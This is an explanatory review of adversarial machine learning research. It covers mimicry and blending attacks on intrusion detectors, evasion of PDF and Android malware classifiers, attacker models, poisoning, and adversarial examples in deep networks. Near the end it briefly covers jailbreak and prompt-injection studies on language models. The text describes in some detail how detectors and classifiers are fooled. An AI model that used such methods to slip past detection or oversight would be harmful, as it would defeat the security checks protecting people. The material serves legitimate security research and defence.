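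Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed how to evade detection with a mimicry attack, in which the intruder hides harmful system calls in a longer sequence that the detector accepts as normal. The added calls do nothing useful. For example, the intruder can ask to open a file that does not exist. The request fails, but the detectors of the time did not check whether calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto found that an intruder could make nearly every system call have no effect in a similar way.

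They also gave an exact condition for when the attack is possible. If A is the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M is the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's goal, a mimicry attack exists if and only if:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

In other words, at least one sequence must be in both sets. A computer can check this quickly for detectors of this type, and the searches in the study took less than a second.

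Wagner and Soto tested the idea on a detector called pH, which they had trained on two days of normal use of a file server. Their first search failed because the published attack they had chosen needed three calls that no accepted sequence could include. They therefore changed the goal from opening an interactive session to adding an administrator's account to the password file. This took eight calls, which their program padded to more than 100 without causing a mismatch. They checked the sequence against the detector's record of normal behaviour but never ran it as a working attack, and they tried only one server program. Wagner and Soto write that Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently reached similar results by different methods in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (2002).

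In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues applied the same principle to network traffic. The scrambled copies of a polymorphic worm still do not look like normal traffic. A detector called PAYL exploited this by recording how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. In a blending attack, the attacker observes normal traffic to estimate the detector's profile, encodes the harmful code in bytes that are common in that traffic, and adds padding to correct the remaining differences.

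Suppose normal traffic consists of the letters e, t and a in the proportions 40%, 36% and 24%. The harmful code has 100 bytes with three different values, which occur 50, 30 and 20 times. The attacker replaces the most common value with e, the next with t and the least common with a. The letter e now makes up 50% of the code rather than 40%, so the attacker adds 15 t's and 10 a's. The resulting 125 bytes contain 50 e's, 45 t's and 30 a's, the same proportions as in normal traffic.

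A real attack packet must also contain the bytes that trigger the flaw and a short program that decodes the rest. If these parts alone look too unusual, padding cannot disguise the packet. Fogla and Lee (2006) proved in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that finding the best blend is NP-complete, even with very simple encoding. This result gives defenders little protection, because the attacker only has to get below the alarm threshold, and standard solvers or hill-climbing can find an approximate solution.

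### Evading PDFrate

PDF files can carry malware that exploits flaws in the programs that open them. PDFrate was a public website that scored uploaded PDFs using 1,000 decision trees. Each tree voted "malicious" or "benign", and a file's score was the share of "malicious" votes. The trees used 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked the live service without access to its trained model.

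Šrndić and Laskov sorted attackers by whether they knew a lot or a little about the features (F), the training data (T) and the classification algorithm (C). This gives eight scenarios, and they tested the four in which the attacker knows a lot about the features. Even then, the attacker's knowledge was incomplete, because PDFrate's designers had described only 135 features. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of these, including 33 that they could only increase.

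The researchers exploited a difference between PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers. PDFrate searched the whole file for certain patterns of text, whereas readers follow an index and skip anything not listed in it. The researchers could therefore add text that changed the score without changing what the file did when opened.

The attackers used two methods to choose the new feature values. In the first, which they also called mimicry, they copied the values of a harmless file. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and used the most promising result. In the second, they trained a support vector machine as a substitute classifier and followed its gradient towards a lower score while staying close to known harmless files. They did this on their own computers and uploaded only the finished files.

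Of the 100 malicious files in the test, 97 originally scored 100%. The attacks reduced the scores as follows:

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | Median score after the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| F | Features | 34% |
| FC | Features and algorithm | 37% |
| FT | Features and training data | 29% |
| FTC | All three | 28% |

The researchers tried only mimicry in the FC and FTC scenarios, because decision trees have no gradient to follow. This is why the FC attacker seems to do worse than one who knows only the features. With mimicry alone, the F attacker reached 42%. If PDFrate had blocked every file that scored above 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have got through in every test except that one.

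Knowledge beyond the features helped attackers surprisingly little. In scenario F, where they knew only the features, the substitute classifier labelled just 61% of PDFrate's own training files correctly, yet attacks designed to fool it still worked on PDFrate. Having the real training data mainly helped attackers predict their success. An attacker who knew the algorithm but lacked the data would have expected a median score of 18% but got 37%. With the data, the attacker would have expected 29% and got 28%.

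PDFrate's designers had suggested defending it by altering some of the malicious training files the way they expected attackers to. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked if the defender guessed the right attack. Against a different attack, the classifier caught fewer than 10% of the files.

### Evolving malicious PDFs

Šrndić and Laskov's attackers needed to know the classifier's features and added text only where PDF readers would ignore it. The attack in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) required only a rough idea of the features and changed the structure of the document itself. Random changes to a PDF often break the malware, so Xu, Qi and Evans tested whether the malware still worked in each altered file.

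Their method, genetic programming, imitates natural selection:

1. Make 48 copies of a malicious file and randomly delete, insert or replace parts of each, taking new parts from harmless PDFs.
2. Open each copy on an isolated virtual computer and check whether it still makes the network requests of the original malware.
3. Replace the copies that no longer work, and keep the working ones with the lowest scores from the detector.
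4. Change these again, and repeat for up to 20 generations or until a working copy passes as benign.

They attacked Šrndić and Laskov's reconstruction of PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, on their own computers. Hidost uses the paths through a PDF's internal structure as features. Hidost's designers had meant it to resist evasion, and in their own test, the strongest attack they could think of had raised the number of missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000.

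Xu and colleagues started with 500 malicious files and found a working, undetected version of every one, for both detectors:

| | PDFrate reconstruction | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original files evaded | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Undetected versions found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980. Most of the others dropped out because their malware showed no network activity on the virtual computer, but a real attacker could avoid this problem by building a suitable test environment. The sample was also narrow because all 500 files exploited one of two flaws in an old version of Adobe's reader. Even before the attack began, Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 working files that the researchers had unpacked and rebuilt for the experiment, while the reconstruction of PDFrate detected 1,378.

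Many of the successful changes were trivial. Inserting a single page from a harmless document got 155 of the files past PDFrate. In one example, added pages reduced the score from 99.8% to 43%, mostly because they contained fonts. Malware authors rarely include text, so PDFrate had learned that a file without fonts is suspicious. This pattern held in the training data, but adding fonts doesn't stop malware from working.

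The attack needs the detector's exact score, so hiding the score would make it much harder, as with hill-climbing on fingerprints. However, attackers could practise on a different detector. For 388 of the 500 files, versions evolved against Hidost also got past PDFrate. The reverse worked for only 2 files, probably because changes to a document's structure affect PDFrate's counts, while changes to the counts often don't affect the structural paths Hidost uses.

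### Feature space and problem space

These studies involve two kinds of object. The problem space contains the real objects, such as PDFs, programs or network packets. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a classifier receives. A feature mapping, φ, turns a real object z into its features x:

φ(z) = x

The inverse-mapping difficulty is that an attacker who calculates a set of feature values must then find a real object that has them. There may be no such object, or none that still does what the attacker wants.

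One of Šrndić and Laskov's files shows how this happens. The gradient method calculated the values in the third column, and the last column gives the features of the file they were able to make:

| Feature | Original file | Calculated values | Real file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Format version | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Number of fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Lower-case letters in author's name | 0 | 2 | 2 |
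| Capital letters in author's name | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Digits in author's name | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other characters in author's name | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |

A file cannot have a negative size, and an eleven-character name cannot have a length of zero. The researchers translated the features one at a time and hoped the result would be close enough.

Changing a malicious file's feature values does not always show how well an attack would work with a real file. PDFrate's designers had tested an attack this way, without making any PDFs. Šrndić and Laskov repeated it on the ten most important features, and detection fell sharply. When they tried to make PDFs with those values, the attack hardly worked, because they could change only five of the ten features and each change also altered other features.

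The problem is less serious for images. Attackers can change each pixel independently and can usually calculate how the change affects the classifier's output, but they can rarely do either with software.

### Conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that every attack on real objects should specify. They used them to compare earlier attacks, including that of Xu and colleagues, with a new one of their own on Android malware:

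| Constraint | Meaning | Evolved PDFs | Android attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Changes the attacker can make | Adding, deleting or replacing parts of the document | Adding code from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | What must still work afterwards | The malware makes the same network requests | The malware runs as before, because the added code never runs |
| Plausibility | How the object looks to a person | The file opens in a PDF reader | The added code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
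| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the attack survives | Fails if the defender removes superficial features such as fonts | Survives removal of redundant code |

Plausibility is the hardest of these to test automatically, and some studies have asked people to judge it. Preprocessing is anything the defender does to the object before it reaches the classifier, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

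Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, η. If T is a series of changes to the original object z, and δ is the change in features that the attacker wanted, the attacker's task is:

minimise over T: f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η)

subject to: T(z) meets all four constraints

The function f is negative when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. An attack in feature space leaves out η and most of the constraints.

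As an invented example, take a malicious app that secretly sends expensive text messages. A detector blocks any app with a score above 0. It starts every app at −2, adds 3 for permission to send texts and adds 1 for contacting an obscure website. The malicious app does both, so it scores 2. The attacker considers three changes:

| Change | Intended effect | Side effects | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
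| Remove the permission to send texts | −3 | None | −1 | Passes, but cannot send texts |
| Add a calendar screen | −2.5 | +1 | 0.5 | Blocked |
| Add a calendar screen and a weather display | −3.5 | +1 | −0.5 | Passes and still works |

In feature space, the first change is the best because it alters only one number. Many harmless apps have the resulting features, but no app with those features can do what this malware is meant to do. The second change also works in feature space, where it gives a score of −0.5. But in a real app, the calendar's code needs access to the user's accounts, which the detector scores as slightly suspicious. This side-effect feature is enough to get the app blocked.

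Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under limits that correctly describe real objects, so a detector with no such feature-space attack is safe from evasion. A feature-space attack does not always guarantee a real one, but it does when the attacker can produce every permitted change in features by a valid change to the object, which is roughly the case for images.

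### Android malware with borrowed code

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of which were malware. The attacker knew everything about the detector, DREBIN, which examines an app's code without running it and scores the app by giving each feature a weight. The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps, together with whatever each piece needed to be valid, and inserted them into the malware behind conditions that are never true. It started with the pieces that lowered the score most after accounting for their estimated side effects.

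The researchers also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 before the attack and Sec-SVM only 4,108. For each detector, the attack produced an undetected version of every app it had detected, except those on which the code-copying tool crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The researchers confirmed that the altered apps installed and started, but they did not test every function.

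Feature-space tests can underestimate or overestimate the danger of an attack. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but one piece of borrowed code can change many features at once. On measures such as size, the altered apps were much the same whichever detector they had to evade, so counting changed features had made the defence look stronger than it was. With PDFrate, the feature-space test overestimated the danger, because an attack that worked on lists of numbers mostly failed with real files.

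One possible defence is a classifier in which adding features to an app can only raise its malware score, so adding harmless code never helps an attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues report that in earlier tests on Windows malware, this defence reduced detection by 13% on average and produced many false positives. They also suspected that attackers could instead insert a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app. Xu and colleagues recommended features based on what a file does, because an attacker cannot easily change these without breaking the malware.

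None of the Berkeley taxonomy's three axes distinguishes attacks in feature space from attacks in problem space. A working app that evades DREBIN and a list of feature values that would evade it if such an app existed are both exploratory integrity attacks. The Berkeley researchers were aware of the difficulty, and Pierazzi and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' 2011 paper among the works that discuss it. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated that only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years focused on malware, and that many of those considered only feature space.

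## Security evaluation with an explicit attacker model

Pierazzi and colleagues' four constraints describe what an attacker can do to a real object. A full description of an attacker also covers what the attacker wants and knows. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed that designers write such a description and simulate the attacker before deploying a classifier.

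Until then, most researchers had chosen one attack on one kind of system and measured the damage. The Cagliari researchers and their co-authors noted in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that such results are hard to apply elsewhere, so an evaluation in a new field often had to start from scratch.

### Reactive and proactive arms races

Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, use the history of image spam to show how defences usually develop. In the mid-2000s, spammers began to put their text into attached images, where text-only filters could not find it. Designers responded by blocking known spam images and running text-recognition software on suspicious ones. Spammers then defeated both defences by adding random noise to the images. Researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features. Image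 spam later declined, but the reason is unclear. The defences may have discouraged spammers, or the images may have taken too much time and bandwidth.

This is a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, and the designer then studies the attack and changes the system, for example by retraining it. In a proactive arms race, the designer takes both roles before the system goes into use:

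1. Model the attacker.
2. Simulate the attack.
3. Measure the damage.
4. If the damage is serious, develop a defence and test the new design in the same way.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues designed a classifier to anticipate an adversary's attack, but only for spam filtering. The Cagliari group later wanted a procedure that would work for any classifier.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

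The 2014 model has four parts. The last column describes the attacker in one of the paper's examples, a spammer who adds innocent words and disguises suspicious ones:

| Part | What the designer specifies | The spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The security violation, how narrowly the attack aims, and a quantity to maximise | Get as much spam as possible past the filter |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters, and what feedback the classifier gives | Knows the features, the type of classifier and the weight of every word |
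| Capability | Whether the attacker can alter training data or only later inputs, how many examples, and which features | Can change any word in any spam message, up to a maximum number, but no legitimate mail or training data |
| Strategy | The changes that best achieve the goal within these limits | Change the words with the largest weights first |

The attacker model takes the attacker's goal and part of the attacker's capability from the Berkeley taxonomy. Until then, researchers had mostly discussed the attacker's knowledge informally, one application at a time.

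*Wild Patterns* later named three levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows everything about the system, which is the worst case for the defender. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, and trains a substitute classifier on similar data. The third level is called "zero knowledge", a slight exaggeration because even this attacker must know roughly what the system examines. For example, adding code that never runs cannot fool a malware detector that only watches what programs do.

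The Cagliari group usually assumed that the attacker knew at least the features and the learning algorithm, because if designers assumed that attackers knew very little, the system would be secure only as long as its details stayed secret.

With these assumptions in place, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem. In *Wild Patterns*, it has this general form:

maximise over D′: A(D′, θ)

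subject to: D′ ∈ Φ(D)

D is the attacker's original set of examples, and Φ(D) contains every altered version that the attacker can make. θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well an altered set, D′, achieves the attacker's goal. In evasion, D′ contains inputs to a trained classifier. In poisoning, D′ contains training examples, and calculating A requires retraining the classifier, as in the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

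For the spammer, the problem becomes:

minimise over x′: Σ wᵢ x′ᵢ

subject to: Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n

Here xᵢ is 1 if the original message contains word i and 0 otherwise, x′ᵢ is the same for the altered message, wᵢ is the word's weight, and n is the maximum number of changes. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer looked for the smallest change that would get a message past the filter. The spammer in this model looks for the lowest score possible with at most n changes, because a designer could move the threshold slightly to stop a message that only just passes.

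Suppose two filters block any message that scores above 0. Filter A gives a spam message a score of 5, and the three most useful changes to the message would lower that score by 4, 2 and 1. Filter B gives the same message a score of 4, and the three most useful changes would each lower it by 1.5. The spammer needs two changes to get past filter A and three to get past filter B, even though filter A gives the original message a higher score.

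### Testing an intrusion detector

A security evaluation curve shows how performance changes as the attack becomes stronger. The horizontal axis might be the number of altered words or the share of poisoned training data. At zero, the curve gives the result of an ordinary test without an attacker.

Biggio and colleagues calculated such curves for a network intrusion detector that, like PAYL, learned how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic. It used a type of support vector machine that learns from normal examples only. The designer had to choose a setting called γ, which determines how closely the classifier's boundary follows individual training examples. The evaluation had four steps:

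1. **Define the attack scenario.** The attacker wants as many later intrusions as possible to pass as normal. They know the features and the type of classifier but not the training data or the trained parameters, and they get no feedback. They can add packets to the training data. Their best strategy is to add packets with the same byte frequencies as the planned intrusions but with the bytes in a different order, so that the packets do no harm and attract no attention.
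2. **Model the data.** The designer specifies which data the attacker changes. In this case, all the legitimate packets and the later intrusions stay as they were, and only the added training packets come from the attacker.
3. **Build the data sets.** The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 packets that a web server had received on one day. They tested it on 20,000 packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. They then added attack packets to the training set until these made up half of it.
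4. **Measure performance.** For each share of attack packets, they retrained the detector and measured how many intrusions it caught at false positive rates of up to 10%.

The second step uses a general formula for each class of data:

P(x | class) = P(x | class, altered) × P(altered | class) + P(x | class, unaltered) × P(unaltered | class)

The designer assumes that examples the attacker has not altered follow the same distribution as the data already collected. This is the usual stationarity assumption, limited to unaltered data.

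Without an attack, the detector worked slightly better with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.01. When attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets, performance at γ = 0.5 suddenly dropped below performance at γ = 0.01, which barely changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%. With a high γ, the classifier treats the area around each training example as normal, so a few attack packets are enough to make it accept similar intrusions. A low γ gives a smoother boundary, which a few unusual examples hardly affect.

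A designer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would therefore choose the wrong setting, unless attackers could supply at most 1% of the training data. The researchers picked these two values of γ to illustrate the problem, so the test does not show how often such reversals happen. They also changed only the feature values and did not build real packets.

In the spam example, eight filters performed almost equally well on unaltered mail. They combined two learning algorithms with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight failed completely once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words per message, but one filter with a 20,000-word vocabulary was clearly the most robust at every smaller number of changes.

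The third example was a system that checked both face and fingerprint. Faking one of them could be enough to get in, although many people believed that an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues set the system to accept one impostor in 1,000 and 90% of genuine users. With a perfect copy of the victim's face alone, an impostor's chance of being accepted rose to 10%, and with a perfect fingerprint alone to about 70%. The researchers gave the impostor the score of a genuine user instead of making fakes, and acknowledged that this might be too pessimistic.

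### The table in *Wild Patterns*

The 2018 revision of *Wild Patterns* summarises the main attacks by what the attacker can alter and what kind of harm results. "Test data" here means the inputs that a trained system receives:

| Attacker can alter | Integrity | Availability | Privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion, also called adversarial examples | – | Model extraction, model inversion and hill-climbing |
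| Training data | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | – |

The rows correspond to the Berkeley axis of influence, and the columns to the security violations in the 2011 version. The names of the attacks replace "exploratory" and "causative", which makes the table easier to read. But the privacy attacks fit their row only loosely, because someone who copies a model by querying it doesn't have to alter anyone else's data.

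The table does not include specificity, which is part of the attacker's goal. *Wild Patterns* splits it into "attack specificity", for the Berkeley sense of "targeted", and "error specificity", for the deep-learning sense. An attacker who wants one particular stop sign to be classified as anything else is targeted in the first sense but not in the second.

The two empty cells reflect the attacks known at the time and how *Wild Patterns* defines the columns. Its availability violations always involve errors, so sponge examples that only slow a system down would not belong in the first cell. The second cell, for privacy attacks through training data, is empty even though Huang and colleagues had described such an attack in 2011.

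### Attackers the designer did not imagine

A simulation covers only the attackers that the designer has thought of, and it may underestimate even these if the designer cannot compute a strong enough attack. Šrndić and Laskov, who designed the PDF malware detector Hidost, found that it resisted their simulated attack. The same attack worked half the time against a simpler, linear classifier, so they attributed Hidost's resistance to its nonlinear boundary. According to *Wild Patterns*, the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too weak for Hidost. Biggio and colleagues responded with an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it on PDFrate.

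Roli and colleagues admitted that their approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. They argued that it can still delay each step of the arms race, because attackers have to spend more time and skill finding new weaknesses, but they did not measure this delay. They also wanted designers to combine this approach with reacting to real attacks. *Wild Patterns* suggests several ways to react, including decoy services that collect new spam and malware, frequent retraining, and experts who check the classifier's decisions.

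The method has also revealed weaknesses before anyone was known to have exploited them. Roli and colleagues write that applying their framework led them to see that self-updating face templates could be poisoned. They also predicted three kinds of attack for the near future: faking other biometric traits such as voice and gait, using disguises against video surveillance, and poisoning programs that sort data into groups. None of these predictions concerned the deep networks that attracted most of the attention from 2014.

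Simulated attackers can also be stronger than real ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. Real intruders usually cannot see or query the model, and simple changes that require no knowledge of it are more practical. A defence against gradient attacks may therefore use a lot of computing power to stop attacks that real intruders do not attempt.

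### Attacker models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still describe attackers in much the same terms. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) analyses 53 papers by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails. It counts 77 papers that specify the attacker's access to the model and 79 that specify the attacker's objective. About 52% of the 77 assume an attacker who can only send queries, and another 27% assume no access to the model.

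*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy models, distinguishes 24 combinations of attacker knowledge and argues that two attacks are comparable only if they assume the same combination. Some papers give so little detail about what the attacker knows that they could fit several combinations.

A paper can also describe a strong attacker without testing against one. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a language model. It describes three attackers, who know nothing of the defence, know that it exists, or know its exact rule, but its experiments directly test the defence against only the first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with stronger attacks and found every one vulnerable, much as had happened with Hidost. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*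 (2026) instead criticises some earlier work for assuming attackers that were too strong, able to change anything in an agent's surroundings.

Security evaluation curves are also still in use. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past cases, with between 1% and 30% of those cases poisoned. With the paper's defence, the system kept all of its original performance when 1% of the cases were poisoned, but only 57% of it when 30% were. Even without poisoning, its performance was modest, and a conventional classifier did much better on the same traffic.

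*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures attack strength by using increasingly capable AI models as the attackers. A ready-made collection of attack strategies helped the weaker models more than the stronger ones.

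## Adversarial examples in deep networks

A deep neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and passes the total through a simple function. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as each of the ten digits. During training, a program calculates how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels of an input image to find how each one affects the error.

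### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used this idea against support vector machines and small neural networks. Their classifiers gave each input a score, g, and passed it as harmless if the score was below 0. The attacker looks for the lowest score within a limited distance of the original input:

minimise over x: g(x)

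subject to: d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious input, d measures the distance between x₀ and the altered input x, and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The attacker repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If x ends up farther than d_max from x₀, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted area. An attacker who doesn't know the trained classifier can follow the gradient of a substitute classifier, as Šrndić and Laskov did against PDFrate.

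The researchers tested the attack on PDF malware, using the number of times each keyword occurs in a file as features and allowing the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Attacks designed on a substitute model, trained on only 100 files labelled by the target, worked nearly as well. Neural networks seemed much more robust, partly because their scores hardly changed far from the boundary, so the attack had no slope to follow. The attack worked much better when the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones.

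### Errors next to ordinary images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They expected that a tiny change to an image would not alter its class. To test this, they searched for the smallest change, r, that makes a network, f, give an image x a label of their choice, l:

minimise: ‖r‖₂

subject to: f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

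Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of r. The researchers found a suitable change for every image they tried and called the altered images adversarial examples. They made one well-known network label unrelated photographs as ostriches, although a person could hardly see the changes. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise 16 times as strong made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

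Researchers disagree about how much of this was new. *Wild Patterns* objects to papers that say adversarial machine learning began in 2014, and describes the disguised spam of 2004 and 2005 as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with first showing that attacks developed against a substitute classifier can work against another. Szegedy and colleagues cited none of this security research. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, credit both Biggio's and Szegedy's groups with demonstrating evasion attacks on neural networks.

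But the two 2013 papers had different results. Biggio and colleagues attacked networks that had a single hidden layer and separated only two classes. Their one demonstration on images, which turned a 3 into a 7, attacked a linear classifier. Szegedy and colleagues showed that leading image networks misclassify images nearly identical to ones they classify correctly, and that an attacker can choose which wrong label they give. Biggio's group has the better claim to credit for the method, and Szegedy's group for the discovery about deep networks.

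### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, scattered among ordinary images as rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, that deep networks behave too much like linear models. They supported it with a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method:

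x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the network's error on an image x with true label y, and θ represents its weights. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, measures how quickly the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so the attack makes each pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, ε. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' search takes many.

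In an invented example, a linear classifier reads a 28-by-28-pixel image as a 7 if its score is above 0 and as a 3 otherwise. Each of the 784 pixels has a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. One image of a 7 has a score of 3, which the classifier converts into a 95% probability that the image is a 7. Every pixel in the image has room to become brighter or darker by 0.1.

| Change to each pixel | Effect on the score | New score | Probability of a 7 |
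|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.1 in a random direction | Typically about 0.14 up or down | About 3 | About 95% |
| 0.1 against the sign of its weight | 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92 down | −0.92 | 28% |

Random changes to pixels mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the score the same way. An attack that changes each pixel by ε shifts a linear model's score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 100 times as many pixels and weights of the same average size, changing each pixel by 0.001 would shift the score as much as changing each by 0.1 in the smaller image.

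Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Altering the images with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. One photograph was misclassified at ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can record.

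The researchers also found that almost any large enough step in the right direction causes an error, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Their theory predicts that different models will make similar mistakes, because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple, nearly linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly nonlinear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

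"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial training, which adds images altered by the fast gradient sign method to the training data with their correct labels. This reduced a deep network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, probably because random changes seldom line up with the network's weights.

### Goals and knowledge in one grid

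Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, published at a conference in 2016, classified attackers of deep networks by goal and knowledge. There are four goals:

| Goal | Example with handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The network becomes less sure that a 4 is a 4 |
| Misclassification | The network reads a 4 as any other digit |
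| Targeted misclassification | The network reads a meaningless pattern of speckles as a 9 |
| Source/target misclassification | The network reads a particular 4 as a 9 |

The scheme combines these with five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data and network | The data, the training method, the network's design and its trained weights |
| Network | The design and trained weights |
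| Training data | Similar data, but no knowledge of the design |
| Oracle | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs |
| Samples | Some inputs with their outputs, but no choice of inputs |

Together, these give 20 types of attack, all of which would be exploratory in the Berkeley taxonomy. The scheme omits tampering with training, slowing a system down and stealing information, but it includes two things missing from the Berkeley axes, which wrong answer the attacker wants and what the attacker knows.

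Papernot and colleagues' attack has the fourth goal and assumes knowledge of the network. It calculates how each pixel affects the score of each class, then changes the pixels that raise the score of the chosen class and lower the scores of the other classes. It succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

Later papers often reduced the five levels to two. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *Wild Patterns* calls attacks with limited knowledge "gray-box". "Black-box" alone is imprecise, because an attacker who sees a probability for every class learns much more from each query than one who sees only the predicted label.

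### Attacks that transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which researchers call transferability. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a collection of digits. Changes just large enough to fool the first network every time fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. Enlarging the changes by more than half raised the rate to 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused errors less than 3% of the time. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore needs larger changes than one who can inspect the target.

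Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that adversarial examples also transfer between different types of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91% of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87%. Deep networks were the most resistant in that comparison, misclassifying at most 38% of the examples made for any one type of model.

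Transfer makes black-box attacks possible, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker copies the target's behaviour roughly and then attacks the copy:

1. Collect a small number of images and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
3. Shift each image slightly in the direction that most affects the substitute's answer, and add the shifted images to the collection.
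4. Ask the target to label the new images, retrain the substitute, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. Make adversarial examples for the substitute and submit them to the target.

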